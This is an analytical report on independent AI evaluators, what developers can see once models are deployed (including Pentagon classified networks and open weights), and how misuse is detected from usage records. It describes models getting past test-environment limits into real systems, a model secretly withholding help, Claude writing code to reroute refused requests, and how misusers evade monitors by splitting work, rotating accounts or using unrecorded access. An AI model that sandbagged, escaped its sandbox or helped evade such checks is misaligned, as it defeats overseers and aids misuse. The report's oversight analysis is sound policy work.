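On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying for Faculty's evaluation directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the same announcement recommends pooled or government funding instead. Anthropic says the work is too urgent to wait for a better arrangement.

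On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions, which are that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings. These conditions would allow an ordinary fee. The condition about other business is more awkward for Accenture, which earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI and so has reason to stay on good terms with the developers. Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage, because Accenture knows how businesses use the models.

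Clubic reports that Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that depend on the company financially, which is a stricter standard than the letter's. Faculty seems unlikely to meet it while Anthropic pays for its work.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. Zvi thinks Goodfire's job looks much like contract work because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, which seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer without telling the public much about them.

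An AI company chooses its evaluators regardless of who pays them, and Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual team members. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, who cannot be chosen or removed by the bank, but it admits that the parallel is imperfect.

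### The developers' reasons

AI companies have serious reasons for restricting evaluators. Information about a model's risks often overlaps with what rivals would most like to know, and a company cannot take back a training method once a competitor has learned it. METR's own classification puts architecture, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category.

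Evaluators are also more useful if they work at several companies, but this worries the companies because someone who has read OpenAI's training records could be working inside Anthropic a few months later. METR has an internal barrier, so even its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. The companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once and having employees watch the embedded teams. OpenAI is still working out cooling-off periods between jobs. Watching the teams would protect secrets but make frank interviews with staff almost impossible.

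OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and Anthropic has said the same. The White House accord does not specify how the reviews should work. The lack of standards is a good reason to begin with pilots and to expect mistakes, but it doesn't explain why the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because there were no standards in September either.

The evaluators' own security is also a concern. On 31 August METR disclosed two incidents. In one, in March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had built the application with AI help, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key, and spent about $600,000 in free credits over three weeks. METR did not notice because its normal work also uses huge amounts of computing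 and nobody was paying a bill.

In the second incident, in May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer, including some output from sensitive models that should not have been there. An independent security researcher reported the flaw. METR found no sign that the attackers had used it, and has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

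Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, got into real computer systems after an outside evaluator misconfigured its test environment and left it open to the internet. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had also gone beyond the intended limits in tests at two of its outside partners.

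OpenAI's answer is to have evaluators read sensitive material only in its offices and on its devices. This would have prevented a leak like the one METR risked in May. But that reasoning supports restricting where evaluators work, and does little to justify limiting which employees they may meet. The arrangement also makes their oversight fragile, because evaluators who lose access to the offices also lose access to the sensitive records.

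### Replies, and a scale for audits

Apollo Research answers the argument from trade secrets by proposing that an outsider review the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information on site to only part of an audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

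Anthropic's agreement with METR is better evidence of what developers will accept than any of these proposals, because a developer with as much to lose as OpenAI has agreed to it. The agreement also seems to allow unwelcome findings. In November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development, and NPR reports that the assessment raised concern in the field. But this is only one report, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

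To show readers how much an audit is worth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on company statements, and a view of risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with auditors taking less for granted.
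- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. The two upper levels are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from deeper access, but the scale is still useful. OpenAI's November agreements provide the kind of material AAL-2 calls for, but most of the questions are as narrow as at AAL-1. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2.

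Even a high level of access describes only what an evaluator could find out, not what they have found. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, had a place in OpenAI's offices well before they had records good enough to support firm conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues also want an unjustified refusal of access to count against the company, a principle lawyers call adverse inference. Otherwise a company that withholds a damaging record looks better than one that hands it over. The rule can work only if the public hears about refusals, which makes Apollo Research's right to disclose a declined statement more valuable.

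It is difficult to decide which refusals are unjustified. Anthropic's reluctance to share its model architecture would probably count as justified, since the company gives a reason and is willing to make exceptions. OpenAI would find it harder to justify preventing an evaluator from talking privately with an employee who wants to, because it can already redact any secrets before the report is published.

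## Models that run where the developer cannot see them

The disputes over embedded evaluators concern records that an AI company has and may not want to share. When a customer runs the model, the company may have no records. What it can see depends on whose computers run the model, who stores the transcripts and what the contract allows.

### Six places to run a model

The table lists the arrangements in order of how much the developer can see, from most to least. These are typical terms, and a contract can change them.

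| Where the model runs | What the developer records | Can it update or stop the model? | Who reviews flagged use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Transcripts, account details, results of automatic checks | Yes, at any time | The developer's staff |
| The same service with no stored records | Usage totals and perhaps results of automatic checks, but no transcripts | Yes, at any time | Mostly software, at the moment of use |
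| A third party's cloud | Whatever the cloud company agrees to pass on | Partly: it supplies new versions, but the cloud company controls the accounts | The cloud company or the customer |
| The customer's own machines | Whatever the customer sends back | It can offer a new version but usually can't stop the old one | The customer |
| An air-gapped or classified network | Nothing, unless it has staff or software inside | Only with the customer's cooperation | The customer's staff, and the developer's if the contract allows |
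| Downloaded open weights | Nothing | No, because old copies keep working | Whoever runs the copy, if anyone |

Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may not want a developer to store their data. The developer's software can still check each request as it arrives and refuse it. But without stored sessions, the developer can't look for earlier cases when a new kind of attack is discovered. OpenAI had to search past sessions to estimate how often GPT-6 Astra secretly withheld help.

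When a model runs on a third party's cloud, evidence of misuse is split between the cloud company, which knows the customer, and the developer, which knows the model's weaknesses. Someone who spreads a harmful project across two clouds may look like an ordinary customer on both.

A customer that runs the model on its own machines decides what to record as well as what to share with the developer. The developer also loses its simplest remedy, which is to cut off access. It can refuse to supply the next version, but the customer can keep running the current one.

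On an air-gapped network, someone has to physically carry records out and new versions in. If the network is also classified, an official must first approve the records for release.

### What three developers can see at the Pentagon

The best evidence about models on classified networks comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon for labeling it a "supply chain risk", because the company had to tell judges what it could still do to a model after delivery.

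Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. Anthropic also can't see the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model.

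Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company can influence how its models work for the Pentagon only before deployment. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. The company has to train a complete replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon then test with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic answers their questions but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

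Anthropic's contract terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

Most of these details come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a motive to play down its control, because the Pentagon was accusing it of having too much. But the Pentagon was well placed to contradict the declaration and offered no evidence against it. Its lawyers argued instead that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

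OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a very different arrangement for the Pentagon's classified work. The model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates the safeguards around it, including classifiers (programs that label suspicious requests or answers) that it can update. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon isn't using the model to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or automate high-stakes decisions. Forward-deployed engineers with security clearances help the government use the model, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

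These terms would give OpenAI much more than Anthropic had. However, the contract clauses OpenAI published deal with permitted uses. The classifiers and cleared staff appear only in the company's description, which leaves unclear whether the researchers read flagged sessions or just advise on improvements. A classifier could also miss surveillance made up of thousands of ordinary-looking requests, each for a summary about one person.

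Google's agreement, signed on 27 April 2026, lets the Pentagon use Gemini, Google's family of models, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, the contract gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its own.

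What Google can see is less clear. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that the company "seems to have limited visibility" into how the Pentagon uses its AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Kirsch hedged the claim, and Google has not published terms as detailed as OpenAI's.

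The type of network therefore doesn't determine what a developer can see. Anthropic handed over a model and could no longer monitor it, while OpenAI says it stayed involved to run the safeguards.

### What forward-deployed engineers add

Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no "direct visibility" into how the Pentagon used its models. By June it reportedly had about six engineers working inside the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon's ban did not apply to this work. According to TechSpot, the engineers guide the agency's use of Mythos and customise it for specific applications, but it is unclear whether they help with live hacking operations.

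Engineers in this position know what a task is for, so they could often tell an authorised intrusion from an analyst breaking into a former partner's email, even if a monitor gave both the same high risk score.

Embedded engineers also know what the customer is running. Once the NSA has customised Mythos with its own instructions and tools, Anthropic may learn little about that version from testing the standard one. An engineer who helped build the setup can tell the developer what to test.

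Users also mention things to a colleague that they wouldn't put in a report. Some problems reach the developer without these informal conversations. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Users report refusals because refusals stop them working. Informal conversations matter most for problems like misuse and unnoticed errors, because a person who is misusing a model has no reason to complain, and someone who receives a plausible but wrong answer may not notice.

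These engineers can provide only limited oversight. Their job is to make the model useful to a paying customer, and six people can see only a little of what a large agency does. Secrecy rules also limit what they can tell colleagues who lack clearance. An engineer might be able to report that a safeguard needs changing, but not describe the case that exposed the weakness.

Asking questions can also make a customer distrust the developer. An Anthropic executive once questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking with one of the Pentagon's software vendors. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, later cited this as a reason to distrust the company, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin rejected the idea that asking "probing questions" makes a supplier an adversary.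 Even so, an engineer at the NSA might decide not to ask them for fear of losing the position.

After the engineers leave, the developer receives only the information that the contract and the software still provide, which is none for a model on Claude Gov's terms. The developer's knowledge of the setup goes out of date as the customer adds tools and changes instructions, and it no longer hears about problems informally. The customer's own staff could make up for some of this loss if the engineers left them a record of the setup, a list of known weaknesses, and a named contact whom they had permission to call.

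### The Pentagon's case for secrecy and control

Prompts can reveal a target, a source or a plan. If a developer stores them, spies have another place to steal them from. METR accidentally exposed a transcript database, which shows that even organisations that think hard about security can leak such records.

The Pentagon's arguments in court were mostly about control. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. Commanders would have good reason to reject that arrangement, since they can't wait for a supplier to respond. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for a role in approving operations. In a March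 statement, it said that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

The fear of a remote shutdown had no basis in how Claude Gov worked. Michael repeated it to the court, then dropped it in his next declaration a week later. The Pentagon now argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. Judge Lin was unconvinced, and in August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She observed that many suppliers could try to add unwanted functions to an update, and that the Pentagon's records did not explain why its own tests would not catch them.

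On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a second designation, made under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges did not need to find a bad motive. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November.

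The Pentagon has a good argument against giving a supplier an off switch, because an enemy might also learn to use it. That argument does not apply to records the supplier can only read. The main objection to sharing records is secrecy, which is a weaker objection if the reader has a security clearance or the records contain only totals.

### The departing employees' case

Hours before Google signed its agreement, more than 600 employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn it down. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) quotes them as saying that the "only way to guarantee" Google would not become associated with serious harms was to reject all classified work.

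Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in June and wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google's restrictions were "even weaker than OpenAI's". Kirsch and the research engineer Sofia Liguori left in October. Mint reports that both feared the company would lose practical control of its models once they entered classified networks.

Google's contract restricts domestic mass surveillance and rules out autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The employees object that Google has little means of discovering a breach. Even if it found one, it would have no clear power to stop that particular use.

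This is convincing as far as Google's own powers go. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* quotes the company's reply that it follows "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts". That process happens before the customer starts using the model, so it doesn't answer the objection. OpenAI has a milder version of the same problem. It can end its contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but only if its classifiers or cleared staff detect the breach.

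Military lawyers, commanders and inspectors general may still be able to enforce the limits. They can all see more than Google can, and some of them have a duty to act. The departing employees have shown that Google would probably not know if the Pentagon had broken the limits, but they have not produced evidence that it has.

A developer can also choose limits that need little monitoring. OpenAI points out that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, and its agreement covers only the cloud. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that must work without a connection, but it doesn't prevent analysts from using a model in the cloud to draw up a list of targets.

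Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned that when AI selects hundreds of targets in a short time, it is "almost impossible" for a person to check them properly. The records might show that an officer approved every target, as the rules required, but an overseer would also need to know how long the officer spent on each one. Someone in the room would notice if it was ten seconds, and so would a remote reviewer if the system stored when it recommended each target and when the officer approved it.

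### Oversight that can continue inside a closed network

A developer can deliver some safeguards with the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests and supplying separate classifiers that run on the customer's network without sending anything out. These keep working after the developer's engineers leave, but they become less effective as users find ways around them. The developer can't adjust them in response, and at the Pentagon each replacement model has to pass a new round of testing. The customer may also switch the classifiers off. Hardware attestation, a signed message from a processor that identifies the software it is running, could in principle reveal that.

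The political difficulty is more serious. The appeals court counted restrictions built into Claude as support for the Pentagon's fears, so an American developer that adds refusals without the customer's agreement now takes a legal risk as well as a commercial one. The developer would be safer agreeing on each refusal in advance and letting the customer test it, so that the customer knows what the model will decline to do before anyone relies on it in an operation.

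The customer's own staff are the obvious people to review flagged sessions, since they have the clearance and the context. Claude Gov already records risk scores, so Pentagon reviewers could open the prompts behind the highest scores and ask the users to explain them. The reviewers would need some independence from the unit they were checking, because a commander under pressure to produce results has little reason to look for problems in the tool that produces them. They would also need a way to report malfunctions to the developer, which may otherwise repeat the same faults in its next model.

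The customer could also send the developer regular summaries without sharing any prompts. For example, the Pentagon could report each month the number of prompts, the number that scored above an agreed risk level, and the model version. If high scores rose from 40 to 400 per 100,000 prompts just after a new version arrived, the developer would know to ask whether the model's behaviour had changed or the users had begun a different kind of work. Even totals can reveal sensitive information, since a sudden rise might show that an operation is coming, but the customer could delay or round the figures.

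This kind of summary is reliable only if the customer is honest. The developer can't tell whether the customer counted every session, and the Hugging Face investigators had the same problem until they obtained a second record. The developer also can't tell whether a month without alerts means that the monitor found nothing or that someone turned it off, unless the summary includes the monitor's results on a few test prompts that both sides agreed on beforehand.

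An inspector with a security clearance who works for neither the developer nor the unit using the model could check much of this. The inspector could read a random sample of transcripts inside the network, compare them with the summaries, and interview users. The developer would receive only the conclusion, for example that the inspector found no breach of the surveillance limit in 500 sessions. OpenAI's cleared researchers are the closest existing equivalent, but they work for a company that wants to keep the contract.

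Finding such inspectors would take time. The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting the company a Top Secret clearance. A customer that wants outside inspection therefore has to arrange it well before the forward-deployed engineers leave. It also has to give the inspectors a right of access that the unit under inspection can't withdraw.

### Open weights

All of these methods depend on a known customer that is willing to cooperate. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such customer. Anyone can download a copy, run it on a private machine and keep no records. The licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer doesn't know who the users are and can't cut off their access. Each copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but a user with some technical skill can often remove them with further training.

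Any outside researcher has white-box access to an open model, and no company can revoke it. Researchers can use this access to learn a great deal about what the published model can do, but they can't see what people do with it or how a particular user has altered a copy.

Overseers regain some visibility when a company hosts an open model for other people. The host can store transcripts, run classifiers and suspend accounts, much as a developer does on its own service. A user who wants to avoid this can download the weights and run the model privately. For private copies, overseers have to rely on outside evidence, such as a victim's complaint, a police investigation, or malicious code that a security company finds on somebody else's computer.

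## Detecting misuse from usage records

A developer that runs a model on its own service usually has more usage records than its staff can read. Customers may create millions of sessions, nearly all of them harmless, so software searches the records first and staff review the sessions it flags.

### From a stored session to a ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of its model Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, in May 2026, someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. The project involved changing how well the virus spreads and evades the immune system.

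The developer first has to record how its system is used. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs that can contain prompts, responses and the results of automatic checks. Account records can also include email addresses, payment details and the network addresses people connect from. The developer can't tell from these records who is supposed to be using a company's account or what their job is, so it has to learn that from the customer.

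A classifier then scores each request as it arrives. It uses only the text of the request, but its builders need people who know how attackers behave to tell them what to look for. The classifier can block a request immediately, as Anthropic's biological classifier did here.

A high score can also flag a session for closer review, and the developer has to decide how high the score must be. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposed plan for responding to incidents with deployed models, lists false alarms, missed cases and data overload among the difficulties of monitoring. People outside the company can also alert the developer to misuse. In one of the paper's hypothetical incidents, the developer learns from investigative journalists that people are misusing its model.

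Next, a reviewer reads the flagged session. The chikungunya application seemed to come from civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute. The research could also have helped to develop a vaccine. Someone who knew the laboratory might have known the real purpose, but Anthropic's reviewers had only the application and what they could find out about the institute. They were worried enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange.

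Investigators then look for other sessions and accounts that belong to the same people. They compare stored details such as network addresses, payment methods and repeated wording, and outside researchers may recognise a name. In this case they found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid the scientists' prompts by using a service with zero data retention, where the developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. But its builders did their own programming through resold and fake accounts outside that service, and they discussed their customers in those sessions.

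Anthropic banned the linked accounts, helped take down the network that relayed the traffic, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest milder responses, such as limiting how often someone can use a model, which features they get, or what they may use it for. The customer's knowledge matters most when a thief has stolen its API key, the code that lets a program use the model. Blocking the key also cuts off the customer, which is best placed to identify its own requests.

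Finally, the developer uses what it has learned to improve the classifiers. Anthropic did this after studying 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The chikungunya platform's operator returned within days of the ban. Anthropic later found that the platform had begun sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude had written much of the code for sending them, which the platform's developers had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals.

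Classifiers that learn from past cases get better at finding similar ones. They may still miss a new kind of misuse, just as OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack favoured the steps the company already knew about. Outside tips and random checks help to find misuse that the classifiers miss.

### Why most flags are false

Misuse is rare, so even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer stores 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 80 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others:

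- 80 per cent of 100 harmful sessions is 80 true flags.
- 0.1 per cent of 9,999,900 harmless sessions is about 10,000 false flags.

Only 0.8 per cent of the flags point to harmful sessions. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing them all takes 840 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Catching all 100 harmful sessions would raise the share of correct flags only to 1 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to about 7 per cent.

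Counting the flags on each account helps much more. Suppose the sessions come from 100,000 accounts with 100 sessions each, and false alarms occur at random. Only about 15 innocent accounts would then get three or more flags. If four accounts produced all the harmful sessions, each would get about 20 flags. Reviewers could examine 19 accounts instead of 10,000 sessions, and about one in five of those accounts would be a real case.

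In practice, false alarms concentrate on certain accounts. A company that tests computer security may set off a cyber classifier all day because its legitimate work looks like an attack. Its account would soon have more than three flags unless someone who knew the customer cleared them.

Misusers can also keep their counts low by spreading their work out. If the 100 harmful sessions came from 100 different accounts, few of those accounts would reach three flags. Anthropic found one propagandist in Bangladesh rotating through 29 accounts. A group developing guided weapons in Yemen split its work so that no single session revealed the purpose. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the job into small, harmless-looking pieces.

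### Reading sessions at random

A developer can also have people read a random sample of sessions, whether or not the classifier flagged them. This can turn up misuse that nobody built a classifier for, but it takes a great deal of reading.

Let p be the share of sessions that are harmful, s the chance that a reviewer recognises a harmful session, and n the number of sessions read. Each reading finds misuse with probability ps and fails to with probability 1 − ps. All n readings fail with probability (1 − ps)^n, so the chance of finding at least one case is:

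1 − (1 − ps)^n

In the example above, p is 1 in 100,000. If reviewers recognise 80 per cent of harmful sessions, they must read about 374,000 sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a harmful one. At five minutes each, that would keep more than 15 people busy for a year.

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one harmful session, a reviewer must read roughly 3/(ps) random sessions, where p is the share of sessions that are harmful and s is the hit rate, the chance that the reviewer recognises a harmful session when reading it. If 1 session in 1,000 is harmful and the hit rate is about 80 per cent, about 3,700 readings are enough. Random review therefore works reasonably well for common kinds of misuse, but small samples can't rule out rare ones. With the same hit rate, an inspector who reads 500 random sessions from a closed network and finds nothing can be 95 per cent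 confident only that fewer than about 1 in 130 are harmful.

The formula is equally sensitive to the reviewer's hit rate. If misusers split up their work so well that a reviewer recognises only 5 per cent of the pieces, the developer needs about 6 million readings. The developer would do better to pick accounts at random and have reviewers read all of each account's activity over several weeks. Reviewers would then see the pieces together, if the misuser used only one account.

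### What developers have caught

The developers' own threat reports are the best public evidence of what usage records can reveal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) covers a large extortion operation, a North Korean job fraud and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, including a suspected job scam run from Cambodia and comment spam from the Philippines. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) summarises OpenAI's February 2026 report, which describes romance scams, fake legal services and a state-linked harassment campaign.

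Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more detail than these summaries about how cases began and how far they had gone. The table shows a selection of the cases.

| Case | First lead | Reported duration or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner | Daily broadcasts |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Batches of 50 posts over several sessions |
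| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic's continuing investigations | At least 8,913 articles |
| Fake dating apps run from China | Not stated | More than 4,700 AI personas and at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Data thieves using a victim's API key | Not stated | About three weeks on one key |
| Attacks on European political parties and media | Not stated | A month on stolen keys |

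Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in the report through its own detections or investigations, and learned of the other two from outside tips. So the records seem to reveal a good deal without outside help. But Anthropic doesn't say what prompted most of its investigations, and the tips added information that the transcripts lacked. In the Central African case, the outside researchers also confirmed the identities of the people involved.

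Developers can help one another detect misuse because people who misuse AI often use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI had seen a banned user return to its service, and its warning led Anthropic to the same kind of work on Claude.

The reports give little detail on how quickly the companies acted, but some dates allow a rough estimate. The French agency's sites published near-identical articles within three minutes on 11 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network had been publishing for at least eleven weeks before Anthropic acted. A former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to write articles, also spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September. Anthropic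 removed the editor's account at least two months after the vote.

Anthropic can still detect misuse early by other standards. Social media companies usually see a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, while an AI developer may see people planning it. Most of the influence content in the report attracted little or no real engagement, and Anthropic stopped several campaigns before they could build an audience.

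Even very heavy misuse may not be stopped quickly. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which it accuses of secretly using Claude's answers to train its own models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 fake accounts, the traffic moved to a second group.

A ban may also come too late to undo the harm. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs on local computers with other models, so the ban had no effect on it.

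Readers can't tell from these reports what share of misuse the companies catch. The 832 banned accounts could be most of the accounts involved in misuse or only a small fraction of them. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones.

### Why a small gap in coverage can hide most misuse

Suppose 10 per cent of the 10 million sessions leave no record. The developer would lose 10 per cent of its detections if misusers behaved like everyone else, but it could lose more because people who want to hide have a reason to choose the unrecorded route. The table assumes, as before, 100 harmful sessions and a classifier that catches 80 per cent of the recorded ones.

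| Harmful sessions without a record | Harmful sessions with a record | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 72 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 90 | 10 | 8 |

In the last row, coverage is still 90 per cent, but the developer catches only a tenth of the misuse it would catch with complete records. Random review is also less effective, because only about 1 in 900,000 recorded sessions is now harmful. Reviewers would have to read about 3.4 million sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a harmful one. The number of confirmed cases falls, so the developer might conclude that misuse has declined.

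Misusers look for weak points like this. The chikungunya platform used zero retention to hide its customers' prompts. Anthropic also reports that staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. The Zhipu staff were avoiding stronger safeguards rather than record-keeping, but their motive was similar.

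A developer that has to leave some use unrecorded can reduce the damage by controlling who gets unrecorded access. If it knows those customers well and checks them beforehand, a misuser can't simply switch to unrecorded use. The developer also needs to watch for customers who resell their access, because checking the company that signed the contract reveals little about the people using the system through it.

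### How long developers keep records

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its business service for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a need to prevent harm requires it. Approved customers can have their prompts and responses left out of these logs. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for its most capable models from 9 June 2026, even for organisations that previously had zero retention.

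Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A classifier that keeps no record of earlier requests might not connect these attempts, but the repetition is obvious in stored records.

Even a 30-day retention period for logs can be too short. If an outsider reports a month-long campaign two weeks after it ends, the logs cover only the second half of the campaign. Developers can keep flagged sessions for longer, but the sessions most useful for studying a new method often were not flagged at the time. Anthropic, for instance, was able to search 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential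 for harm.

Customers have good reasons to want short retention or none. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged documents, and a bank's may contain information that could move markets. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many companies would also have to notify their own customers and change contracts before another firm could hold their data. Once a developer deletes records, nobody can steal them and its staff can't misuse them. To limit misuse by staff, Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to open conversations, normally after a flag, and records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

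Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to preserve usage records without having their own staff read them. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of the records and sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but can't see the conversation unless the customer shares it.

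Review by the customer works well for cases such as stolen keys or a rogue employee, because the customer knows who should be doing what. It works badly if the customer is the misuser, because the flag goes to the people who are trying to hide the misuse. Under OpenAI's design, the company can still act against such a customer, but it can't determine from a category and a severity level whether a virus laboratory is working on a vaccine or a weapon. In a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the open problems with such systems.

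OpenAI also reserves the right to keep and read flagged content from particular customers when it needs to investigate severe risks. But it notifies these customers in writing first, which gives a customer who is misusing the system time to stop or move elsewhere.

The change has opened a temporary gap in Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that in November 2026 eligible customers could use Fable 5.2, the company's strongest widely available model, with zero retention until the new system was ready. Classifiers still checked each request as it arrived, and Anthropic could withdraw the option if someone abused it. But for those customers, Anthropic had given up searching across requests, which it had called necessary in June.

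### Summaries that hide individual conversations

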